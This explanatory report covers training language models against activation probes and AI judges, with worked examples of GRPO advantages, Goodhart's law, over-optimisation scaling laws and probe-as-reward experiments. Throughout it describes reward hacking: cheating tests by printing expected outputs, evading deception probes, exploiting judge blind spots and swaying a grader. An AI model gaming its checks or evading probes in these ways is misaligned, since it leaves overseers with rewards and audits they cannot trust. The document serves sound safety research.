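# Training Language Models Against Internal Probes and Against Other Models' Judgments: Does Goodhart's Law Spoil the Signal?

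## What does it mean to train a model against a probe or another model's verdict?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then adjust it so that its answers are useful. Much of that adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer can be an answer key for arithmetic or a set of tests for a program. Nobody has an answer key for honesty or for a fair summary of a long document, so those scores must come from somewhere else.

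The training signal can come from a probe, a small classifier that takes in the model's internal activity and returns a number for a single property, such as deception. It can also come from a judge, a second language model that reads the finished answer and gives a verdict. Both make mistakes, and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to fail once someone optimises it) suggests that the model will learn to exploit those mistakes during training. Researchers also hope to use probes to audit models whose words they cannot trust, and training against a probe could make it useless for that purpose.

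In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained. The *proxy* is the score that training optimises, and the *gold measure* is the trusted measure of what the developer wants, such as a checked answer. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train after gains in the proxy score stop improving the gold score.

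### The training loop

Many of the experiments in this area use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced. One step of it runs as follows. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt. The scorer gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

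A*ᵢ* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In this basic version, all tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update reinforces a bad step in a highly rewarded answer as much as the good ones.

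Suppose a model writes a group of four answers to a programming task. Answer A solves the problem, B passes the tests by printing the expected outputs, and C and D are honest attempts with bugs. The task reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. We then add a probe that estimates the chance that an answer is a cheat, and subtract its score from the task reward.

| Answer | Task reward | Advantage, task reward alone | Probe score | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
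|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real solution | 1 | +1.00 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.70 |
| B: prints expected outputs | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
| C: honest, buggy | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.73 |
| D: honest, buggy | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.73 |

With the task reward alone, GRPO reinforces the cheat and the solution equally. The probe penalty makes the advantage of B, the cheat, negative, but B still gets a higher reward than the honest failures. B would rank below them only if the weight on the probe exceeded 1.25.

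Suppose the policy later produces a version of B that cheats just as much but gets a probe score of 0.1. Its reward is then 0.9, and the four advantages return to +1, +1, −1 and −1, as if there were no probe. The advantages would be the same if B had become an honest solution with the same probe score. GRPO can't distinguish the two cases because it receives only one number per answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward, which matters when the scorer is noisy. If all four rewards are equal, the formula divides by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, so the policy learns nothing from the group. But if all four answers fail the tests and receive probe scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12, the advantages are again +1 and −1. A difference of 0.02 in probe score now pushes the policy as hard as the difference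 between a working program and a broken one did before.

GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, typically the policy before training. This limits how far the policy can shift toward outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes, but the penalty applies equally to useful changes. Group sizes and penalties vary widely: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04, while Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used groups of eight and no KL penalty.

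### Activations and linear probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations, and they carry information that the visible text may not. Write **h** for the list at one token and one layer. A linear probe multiplies each entry of **h** by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

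p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A total of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, and a total of −2.2 gives 0.10. **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far **h** lies along it.

To fit the probe, a researcher collects texts with labels (deceptive or honest, say), runs them through the model, records the activations, and finds the **w** and *b* whose scores best match the labels. The match is usually measured with cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident wrong score much more than an uncertain one. The language model's own weights don't change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fitted probes of this kind at Google DeepMind, on a layer from the middle of the model, to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages **w**·**h** over all tokens, and the system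 acts when the score passes a threshold. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Google has used this work to deploy such probes to monitor incoming requests, not as a source of reward.

Probes can look close to perfect on clean test data, where no answers have been optimised against them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fitted a probe at each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, using the activation at the answer's last token. The best layer separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999 (defined below; 1 is perfect). Training against a probe can reduce its accuracy, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) suggests. Its early probes, which used the average or the last token, were very sensitive to answer length, and the policy easily evaded them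 as its answers grew longer. The paper then switched to a probe with an attention step, which picks out the informative tokens and does not depend on length in the same way. It fitted this probe at five depths of a 36-layer model and kept the layer with the best AUROC on data not used for fitting.

### Judges and AI feedback

Using one model's judgments to train another is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer over another with an AI's. It matters how closely the two probabilities agree and how the disagreement affects the model being trained.

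A developer can use a judge model's verdicts to train a policy in two ways. One is to collect the judge's preferences between pairs of answers and train a separate reward model to predict them. The other is to ask the judge for a rating during training and use that rating as the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tried both on summarisation and dialogue, and found that using the ratings directly worked better. It also reported gains over a supervised baseline when the judge was no larger than the policy, and even when the judge was the same checkpoint from which the policy started. So the training can help even if the judge isn't stronger than the policy, at least with the amount of optimisation used in that work.

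Two recent set-ups use a direct judge. Wang gave the judge a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and asked whether the final answer was right, yes or no. The reward was the sigmoid of the difference between the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No". Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used harder, competition-style problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They asked the judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. They chose this pairing to mimic a future in which last year's system supervises the training of this year's.

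A wrong answer that a judge accepts can look like an ordinary slip. In one of Wang's runs, the problem asked for the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy reasoned correctly until the last line, where it wrote 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the policy's size, gave the answer a reward of 0.82.

Probes and judges can have similar mathematical forms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a language model whose word-prediction layer has been replaced by a linear projection from the final hidden state to one number. That number is a weighted sum of activations, so the projection is a linear probe on the last layer. Wang's judge has nearly the same form, since a language model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is also a weighted sum of its last activations. But developers normally train the whole network under a reward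 model's head, whereas they fit a probe without changing the network. A reward model or judge is also separate from the model being trained, while a probe may use that model's own activations. Developers have trained against reward models for years, so training on activations is not in itself new. The newer case is a reward that depends on the policy's own middle layers, or on a judge that the policy has surpassed in ability.

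### Choices that change the outcome

Experiments that sound alike often differ in ways that decide the result.

A developer can keep a scorer frozen or refit it during training. The judges used by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues stayed frozen, so any blind spots they started with lasted throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* also tried an iterative variant, in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's newest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. Refitting can correct a flaw in the scorer soon after the policy begins to exploit it. Refitting a probe also changes what training selects for. A policy can evade a frozen probe by moving away from one direction **w**, but to evade a probe that is repeatedly refitted, it has to make the property hard for any such probe to find.

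Which model's activations the probe takes as input matters just as much. If they are the policy's own, the policy can raise its score by writing something different or by writing the same text with different activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, prevented the second in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter open model, to correct its own factual errors, and computed the reward by running the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so only a change in the text could change the score.

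The third choice is whether gradients flow through the probe. GRPO uses the probe's score only to scale the update and doesn't differentiate through the probe, so the policy has to sample a low-scoring answer before training can reinforce it. A developer could instead put the probe's output directly into the training loss and differentiate it. The derivative of p with respect to **h** is p(1 − p)**w**, so each update would push the activations back along the probe's direction, without the policy first having to sample a low-scoring answer. We can infer little about one method from results with the other.

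Finally, the scorer's output can be the whole reward or only part of it. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so that gibberish with a high probe score would still get no reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability as the reward for chat models. On a Llama model, successful attacks fell to 4% and 15% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but all 15 checkpoints lost to the untrained policy on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness. When the reward included a helpfulness term, the Llama policy beat the original, but a Qwen policy trained with the same term still fell short of its original, so the fix does not work in general. A detector can also be used less directly, to advise the people or models who label answers, in which case its errors reach the policy only when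 a labeller follows them.

### Measuring whether the scorer still works

Detecting a scorer's failure requires comparing its scores with the gold measure. Suppose that before training, a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. After training, the policy still gets 60 right, but the judge accepts 57 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones.

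| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Answers the judge accepts | 66% | 89% |
| True positive rate (right answers accepted) | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate (wrong answers accepted) | 30% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Someone who watched only the reward would see acceptance climb by 23 points and call the run a success.

AUROC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For a deception probe, it is the chance that a random deceptive answer ranks above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The verdicts here are yes or no, so the first value is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 for the correctly ordered pairs, plus half of the 0.34 that tie, which gives 0.80. AUROC depends only on order, so some failures don't change it. If training raises the scores of right and wrong answers by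 the same amount, more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold but AUROC stays the same.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, MCC, is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. With TP and FP for the right and wrong answers accepted, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers rejected, it is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The first column gives (54·28 − 12·6)/√(66·60·34·40), or 0.62. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC because the measure uses all four counts and detects when a judge has become too harsh or too lenient. But MCC can also fall when nothing has been exploited. If the policy improves until 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge keeps its rates of 90% and 30%, MCC drops to 0.49. A fall in MCC is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking when accuracy is flat or also falling.

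Wang's logs contain a real case much like the invented one. A policy with half a billion parameters was trained for 150 steps against a judge six times its size. On 200 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The same recipe with correct answers as the reward also gave this small policy no detectable gain, so the judge alone does not explain why accuracy failed to improve. Even so, the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 24 to 66 percentage points.

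Any training of this kind raises two questions. The first is whether it harms performance on the gold measure, the scorer's ability to tell good from bad, or something neither of them covers. The second is whether any such harm is self-limiting, meaning that it stops growing on its own because further optimisation no longer raises the score or no longer finds the loophole.

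## Why does a good measure fail when it is optimised, and can the failure stop by itself?

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, quotes his warning that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The links between a probe's score and honesty, and between a judge's verdict and correctness, are regularities of this kind. The developer observes them on ordinary answers, then puts pressure on them by using the score or verdict as a reward in training.

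Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Some get worse with further training, while others only make the gains smaller than they look. Manheim and Garrabrant (*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018) distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for a noisy score also selects for lucky errors. Kenton and colleagues' judge votes eight times on each answer, and the votes can differ. Of two equally good answers, the luckier one gets more votes and more reinforcement, so the answers with the highest scores are on average somewhat worse than their scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the size of the effect for a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise, with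 both normally distributed:

expected quality = average quality + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a real gain in quality. Quality never falls as the proxy rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain a policy that gets worse. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to correct for, since the developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

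*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy's answers into a region where the measure no longer tracks its target. For example, a researcher might fit a probe on answers of ordinary length, and training might then produce answers three times as long, on which nobody has checked the probe. This seems to have happened to the early probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, which the policy evaded as its answers grew longer. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the data the developer used to check the scorer may contain no sign of them.

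In *causal* Goodhart, the developer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose the correct answers a judge has seen tend to include a check of the result, because careful writers tend both to check their work and to get it right. If the judge gives credit for the check, training will produce answers that end with a paragraph of checking. That paragraph was a sign of care and does not cause correctness. A deception probe can fail in the same way. If the deceptive texts used to fit it were mostly role-play, its direction may partly track role-play, and a policy can remove that part of the signal and keep deceiving.

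In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals deliberately influences the proxy. For example, a policy might recognise that a judge will grade its answer and write a passage meant to sway that judge. Gao and colleagues expected no such behaviour in their experiments because their GPT-3-generation models were too weak for it, but they warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models became capable enough.

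The four often occur together and can be hard to tell apart from a training log. For judging whether the damage stops, the most useful distinction is between noise, which wastes some of the optimisation, and the other three, which can make further optimisation harmful.

### A proxy that helps and then hurts

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. A base model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which answer C has a lot of.

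| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks excellent on the base model's answers, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. It correctly ranks A above B, and its one serious mistake is on an answer that appears twice in a hundred samples.

Now optimise the proxy with a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the new policy π and the base policy π₀ is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the policies agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The policy that maximises the mean proxy minus λ times this divergence has an exact form:

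π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(proxy(y)/λ)

So the optimum is the base distribution, reweighted toward high proxy scores. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation. At λ = 0.1, B's weight relative to A is multiplied by exp(−0.14/0.1) = 0.25, and C's by exp(0.02/0.1) = 1.22. Multiplying these factors by the base probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the second row below. Gans states only the starting quality and the limit of 0.4; the rows between them were calculated for this report from his formula and numbers.

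| λ | A | B | C | Mean proxy | Mean quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.034 | 0.918 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The mean proxy rises in every row. Quality also rises at first, because the policy replaces B with A, and peaks near λ = 0.034. By λ = 0.01 almost no B is left, so the policy can raise the proxy further only by replacing A with C. Among the remaining answers, the correlation between proxy and quality is almost exactly −1.

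In this example the damage stops growing at 0.400, because the policy can't raise its score any further by switching to a worse answer. Harm may still be large after it stops growing, so a flat curve late in training is weak evidence that a run is healthy.

### What it takes to make a proxy unhackable

One response is to look for a proxy without such a flaw. Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy while lowering the expected true reward. Their answer is very restrictive. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises it, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does, except in trivial cases such as a reward that is the same for everything.

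A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still fail when it is optimised. Suppose answers A, B and C still have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy that always gives B has a mean quality of 0.60 and a mean proxy score of 0.50. A policy that gives A 30% of the time and C otherwise has a mean of 0.55 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score by 0.05 and lowers quality by 0.05. To prevent this for all mixtures of the three answers, the proxy would have to equal the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

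No realistic probe or judge will meet that condition. But the theorem only concerns whether a harmful change exists, and training may never make that change. With the corrected proxy above, heavy optimisation ends at A, the best answer, so the end result is harmless even though the proxy is hackable. The theorem rules out a guarantee against harm, but we need measurements to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular proxy and when it would begin.

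### How far optimisation goes before the peak

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements in 2022. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores were the gold measure. They also used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. In the main experiments, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways.

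The two methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n, so 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give only 10.0.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain over the base model, where α and β are constants estimated from the data:

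best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how useful the proxy is at the start and β how quickly it stops being useful. The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the original formulas gives the height of each peak.

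| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak, d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·d* |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2d* | about 2.7d* |

Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The decline after the peak is therefore gentler for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also uses much more KL for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

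The best-of-n formula was chosen using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the result at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up for longer. More preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence about a policy far stronger than its judge.

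Past the peak, both formulas fall without limit, and nothing in either one stops the damage. Gao and colleagues attributed the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, reasoning that simple noise cannot make the gold score fall. They did not test this interpretation separately.

Their formula does suggest one remedy. Suppose that a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

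k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each refit therefore pushes the peak outward, so with k stages it is k times as far away and k times as high. This can't hold for large k, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail below some minimum distance per stage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about refitting. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, they argue that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

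Over-optimisation of this shape also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold measure, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a familiar loophole, changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

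Experiments with language-model judges don't always show this hump. The policy's accuracy can stay roughly flat while the judge's approval climbs. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's own labels, so the policy had real information to gain at first. A policy may gain little from a judge that never saw the correct answers if it already does the task about as well as the judge. The 2022 curves are best read as describing learned reward models, and their α and β shouldn't be applied to a judge or a probe.

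### Levelling off and turning down

Recent theory gives some reason to expect a plateau, at least under ideal conditions. Aouad and colleagues treat the quality of each possible answer as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between answers and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. Then no method whatever can improve mean quality by more than

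σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the chance that a given answer is a suitable reply to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the familiar limit from staying close to the base policy. The second term reflects how few answers the developer has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best estimate of any other answer's quality is the average, so the developer can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M. The best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by about 37%.

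They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-logarithm form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. They optimised using best-of-n or the exponential reweighting from the three-answer example. They did not train a policy, and training might behave differently.

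In the theory's proof, the proxy score for each answer is that answer's expected quality given all the data. The mean score of any policy therefore equals its expected true quality, so more optimisation can't do harm on average, and gains level off and stay there. Further optimisation can lower average quality only if the proxy is wrong about some answers in a way that better use of the same evidence would have corrected. In Gans's example, the proxy should have discounted C but did not.

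For probes and judges, whether the failure stops by itself therefore depends on their calibration on the answers that training makes common. A judge would lead to a plateau if 80% of the answers it accepts with 80% confidence were right, even among strange new answers. But developers usually check calibration on the base model's answers, where C rarely appears.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty keeps the policy near a model whose behaviour the developer knows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart: Regularizing RLHF with KL Divergence Does Not Mitigate Heavy-Tailed Reward Misspecification*, Kwa and colleagues (2024) argue that this does not guarantee safety when the error in the reward has a heavy tail. An error has a heavy tail if huge values are rare but much less rare than under a normal or an exponential distribution.

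A short calculation shows why the tail matters. Let q be the base model's probability of producing an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t. A new policy could follow the base model, except that with a small probability δ it produces one of these overrated answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most δ·log(1/q), and its mean proxy score is higher by roughly δ·t or more.

With a heavy tail such as q = 1/t², t = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.001 give a KL divergence of at most 0.028 nats and raise the mean proxy by at least about 1,000. A larger t raises the proxy by much more than it raises the divergence, so for any fixed λ the optimiser can increase the penalised reward without limit. Only 1 answer in 1,000 changes. If the errors are unrelated to quality, mean quality therefore stays about the same despite the enormous gain in the proxy.

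With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, an answer that rare has an error of only about 7, and the same KL yields a gain of about 0.007. Each additional unit of error requires more KL than the last, so the penalty works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a related conclusion without any KL penalty. In their model, the measure is the goal plus an error, and normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

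A probe's score after the squeezing step lies between 0 and 1, as does a judge's share of favourable votes. Moving a fraction δ of the answers can therefore raise the mean score by at most δ, so the argument from heavy tails fails. That argument could apply if a developer rewarded the probe's raw total, **w**·**h** + b, which has no fixed bound. GRPO also limits each answer's advantage, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, whatever the reward.

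None of this prevents over-optimisation. All the proxy scores in Gans's example lie between 0.48 and 0.64, yet heavy optimisation still cuts mean quality from 0.743 to 0.400. A correctness probe used as a reward has also collapsed in practice. A bounded score prevents a negligible change in policy from earning an unlimited reward, but the policy can still move all its answers, step by step, to the ones that the scorer slightly overrates.

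### Reasons the damage might stop growing

If damage stops in a real run, something about the set-up must be stopping it. Four plausible hypotheses could explain this, and they imply different things about what would start the damage again.

The simplest explanation for a plateau is a *KL budget*. With λ fixed at 0.1, the policy in the three-answer example settles at a quality of 0.824 however long training continues. To commit fully to a loophole, the policy needs a KL divergence from the base model equal to the logarithm of one over the loophole's base probability. This is 3.9 nats for answer C, and 13.8 nats for an answer that the base model gives once in a million samples. A budget well below the required divergence keeps the policy from relying on the loophole completely. But when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from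 the base model. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping early. They cautioned that this might depend on the training settings. If the budget explains a plateau, loosening it should make quality fall again. This explanation cannot apply to runs without a KL penalty, such as Wang's.

A *capped reward* could also stop the failure. Once every answer in a group earns the maximum, GRPO's advantages are all zero and learning stops. Whether this helps depends on where the cap lies. If the proxy in Gans's example could not exceed 0.62, answers A and C would tie, and unlimited optimisation would remove B but leave A and C in their original ratio of 49 to 2. Mean quality would end at 0.880, higher than at any point in the table above. With a cap of 0.63, C still scores slightly higher than A, and mean quality still ends at 0.400. With a cap of 0.48, all three answers tie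 and the policy learns nothing. So a cap protects if the best honest answers reach it, which a developer cannot easily know in advance. Noise in the score can also undo the protection, since GRPO would magnify the noise.

Perhaps *the intended behaviour is easier to learn* than the loophole. Then the policy learns to do the task and earns nearly full reward, which leaves little incentive to look for anything else. But a slow failure can look the same at first. In the example, if 1/λ measures the amount of optimisation, B falls to a tenth of A's probability at about 16, but C does not overtake A until 160. Anyone who stopped measuring at 50 would see a healthy policy and might mistake a slow failure for a self-limiting one. There is also evidence that loopholes can be easier to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that models with less capacity, or with a smaller KL budget, relied more on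 simple features such as length. In the Fudan survey, Wang and colleagues go further and argue that policies move into an evaluator's blind spots because high rewards are easier to earn there. Which behaviour is easier to learn probably depends on the task and the model, and a harder task should favour the loophole.

The last possible explanation for the plateau is too little exploration. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. At a base rate of 2%, answer C appears at least once in 15% of groups of eight and in 73% of groups of 64, so the policy will soon produce it. A loophole with a rate of one in a million would probably never turn up in a run of 100,000 samples. This protection is fragile because the rate changes as the policy changes, and an ordinary improvement in style might make a rare trick common. If lack of exploration explains the plateau, then more samples, a higher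 sampling temperature or a few examples of the trick in the training data should each end it. The protection also disappears if the developer differentiates through the probe.

### When exploitation comes first

The policy can instead find the loophole early, and the reward it earns there removes the pressure to learn the task. This can happen even if the loophole scores no higher than doing the task, as long as exploiting it is more common at the start.

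A model might solve a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts and pass the tests by cheating in 10%. Both receive a reward of 1, and the other 89% of attempts receive 0. Optimisation raises the shares of honest solutions and cheats by the same factor, so their ratio remains 1 to 10. Once the failures are gone, 9% of answers are honest and 91% are cheats. Every answer then receives the full reward, so training no longer pushes the policy in either direction. The cap on the reward therefore keeps the cheating in place in this case, although it might have protected the policy. Without the loophole, the same training would have brought the honest share close to 100%.

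Real runs could be worse than this idealised one because, with small groups, the ratio drifts by chance and the rarer behaviour is more likely to disappear altogether. The developer would then see the policy pass, even though it would no longer make honest attempts for training to reinforce.

A probe that detects the cheats could slowly reverse the process. If it reduces their reward from 1 to 0.9, then on the same scale of 1/λ, the cheats overtake the failures at about 2.4, but the honest solutions catch up with the cheats only at about 23. For most of that range, the policy produces mainly cheats.

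## What happens when a probe supplies the reward?

A probe that lowers the reward for cheating helps only while it still detects the cheating. Two experiments from 2026 gave opposite results on how long that lasts. In one, training against a probe that was almost perfect on ordinary answers wrecked a small model within 100 steps. In the other, a larger model trained on probe scores made fewer factual errors and got much better at correcting the ones it did make. The experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the results alone why one worked and the other failed, but other experiments have varied some of the differences one at a time.

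### The sycophancy penalty of 2024

The idea of putting a probe into the reward is older than either experiment. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human preferences can make sycophancy worse, perhaps because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a linear probe to the activations of the reward model (not the policy's) and subtracted its score from the reward:

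new reward = R − λS

Here R is the original reward and S is the probe's sycophancy score. λ was set so that, over 32 answers to one request, λS varied three quarters as much as R on average, which gave the original reward the greater weight.

To test it, they had a chat model comment on 300 poems under three conditions: with no hint of the user's opinion, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether each hint had made the feedback more positive. A model that ignores the user's opinion gets more positive feedback judgments at similar rates for both hints, so the gap between the rates measures sycophancy. They sampled up to 32 comments per request and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalised reward.

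*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites this result as early evidence for penalising a probe's predictions during training, but Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy on their reward. By the formula in the previous section, choosing the best of 32 answers moves the output only 2.5 nats from the original model. Every candidate comes from that model, so the policy had no chance to learn to evade the probe. They also removed the squeezing step from the probe's output, so S has no upper or lower bound, and a policy trained on it could run into the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

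### A probe that selects well and trains badly

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used the same probe to select answers and to train the model. The paper is a Stanford course project report with one training run from each of two starting points. In the task, Countdown, the model is given three or four small numbers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each number exactly once to reach the target. A short program checks the equation, so the gold measure is exact.

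The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model already trained on worked examples. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained it for 100 steps on the checker's verdicts with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The accuracy of the model's first answer rose from 29% to 55%.

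They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. Its input is a single activation vector from layer 16, at the marker that closes the model's reasoning. On 406 held-out problems it reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.90 for a probe on the model before reinforcement learning. Training on correct answers evidently made correctness easier to decode. A probe on random tokens in the reasoning reached only 0.56.

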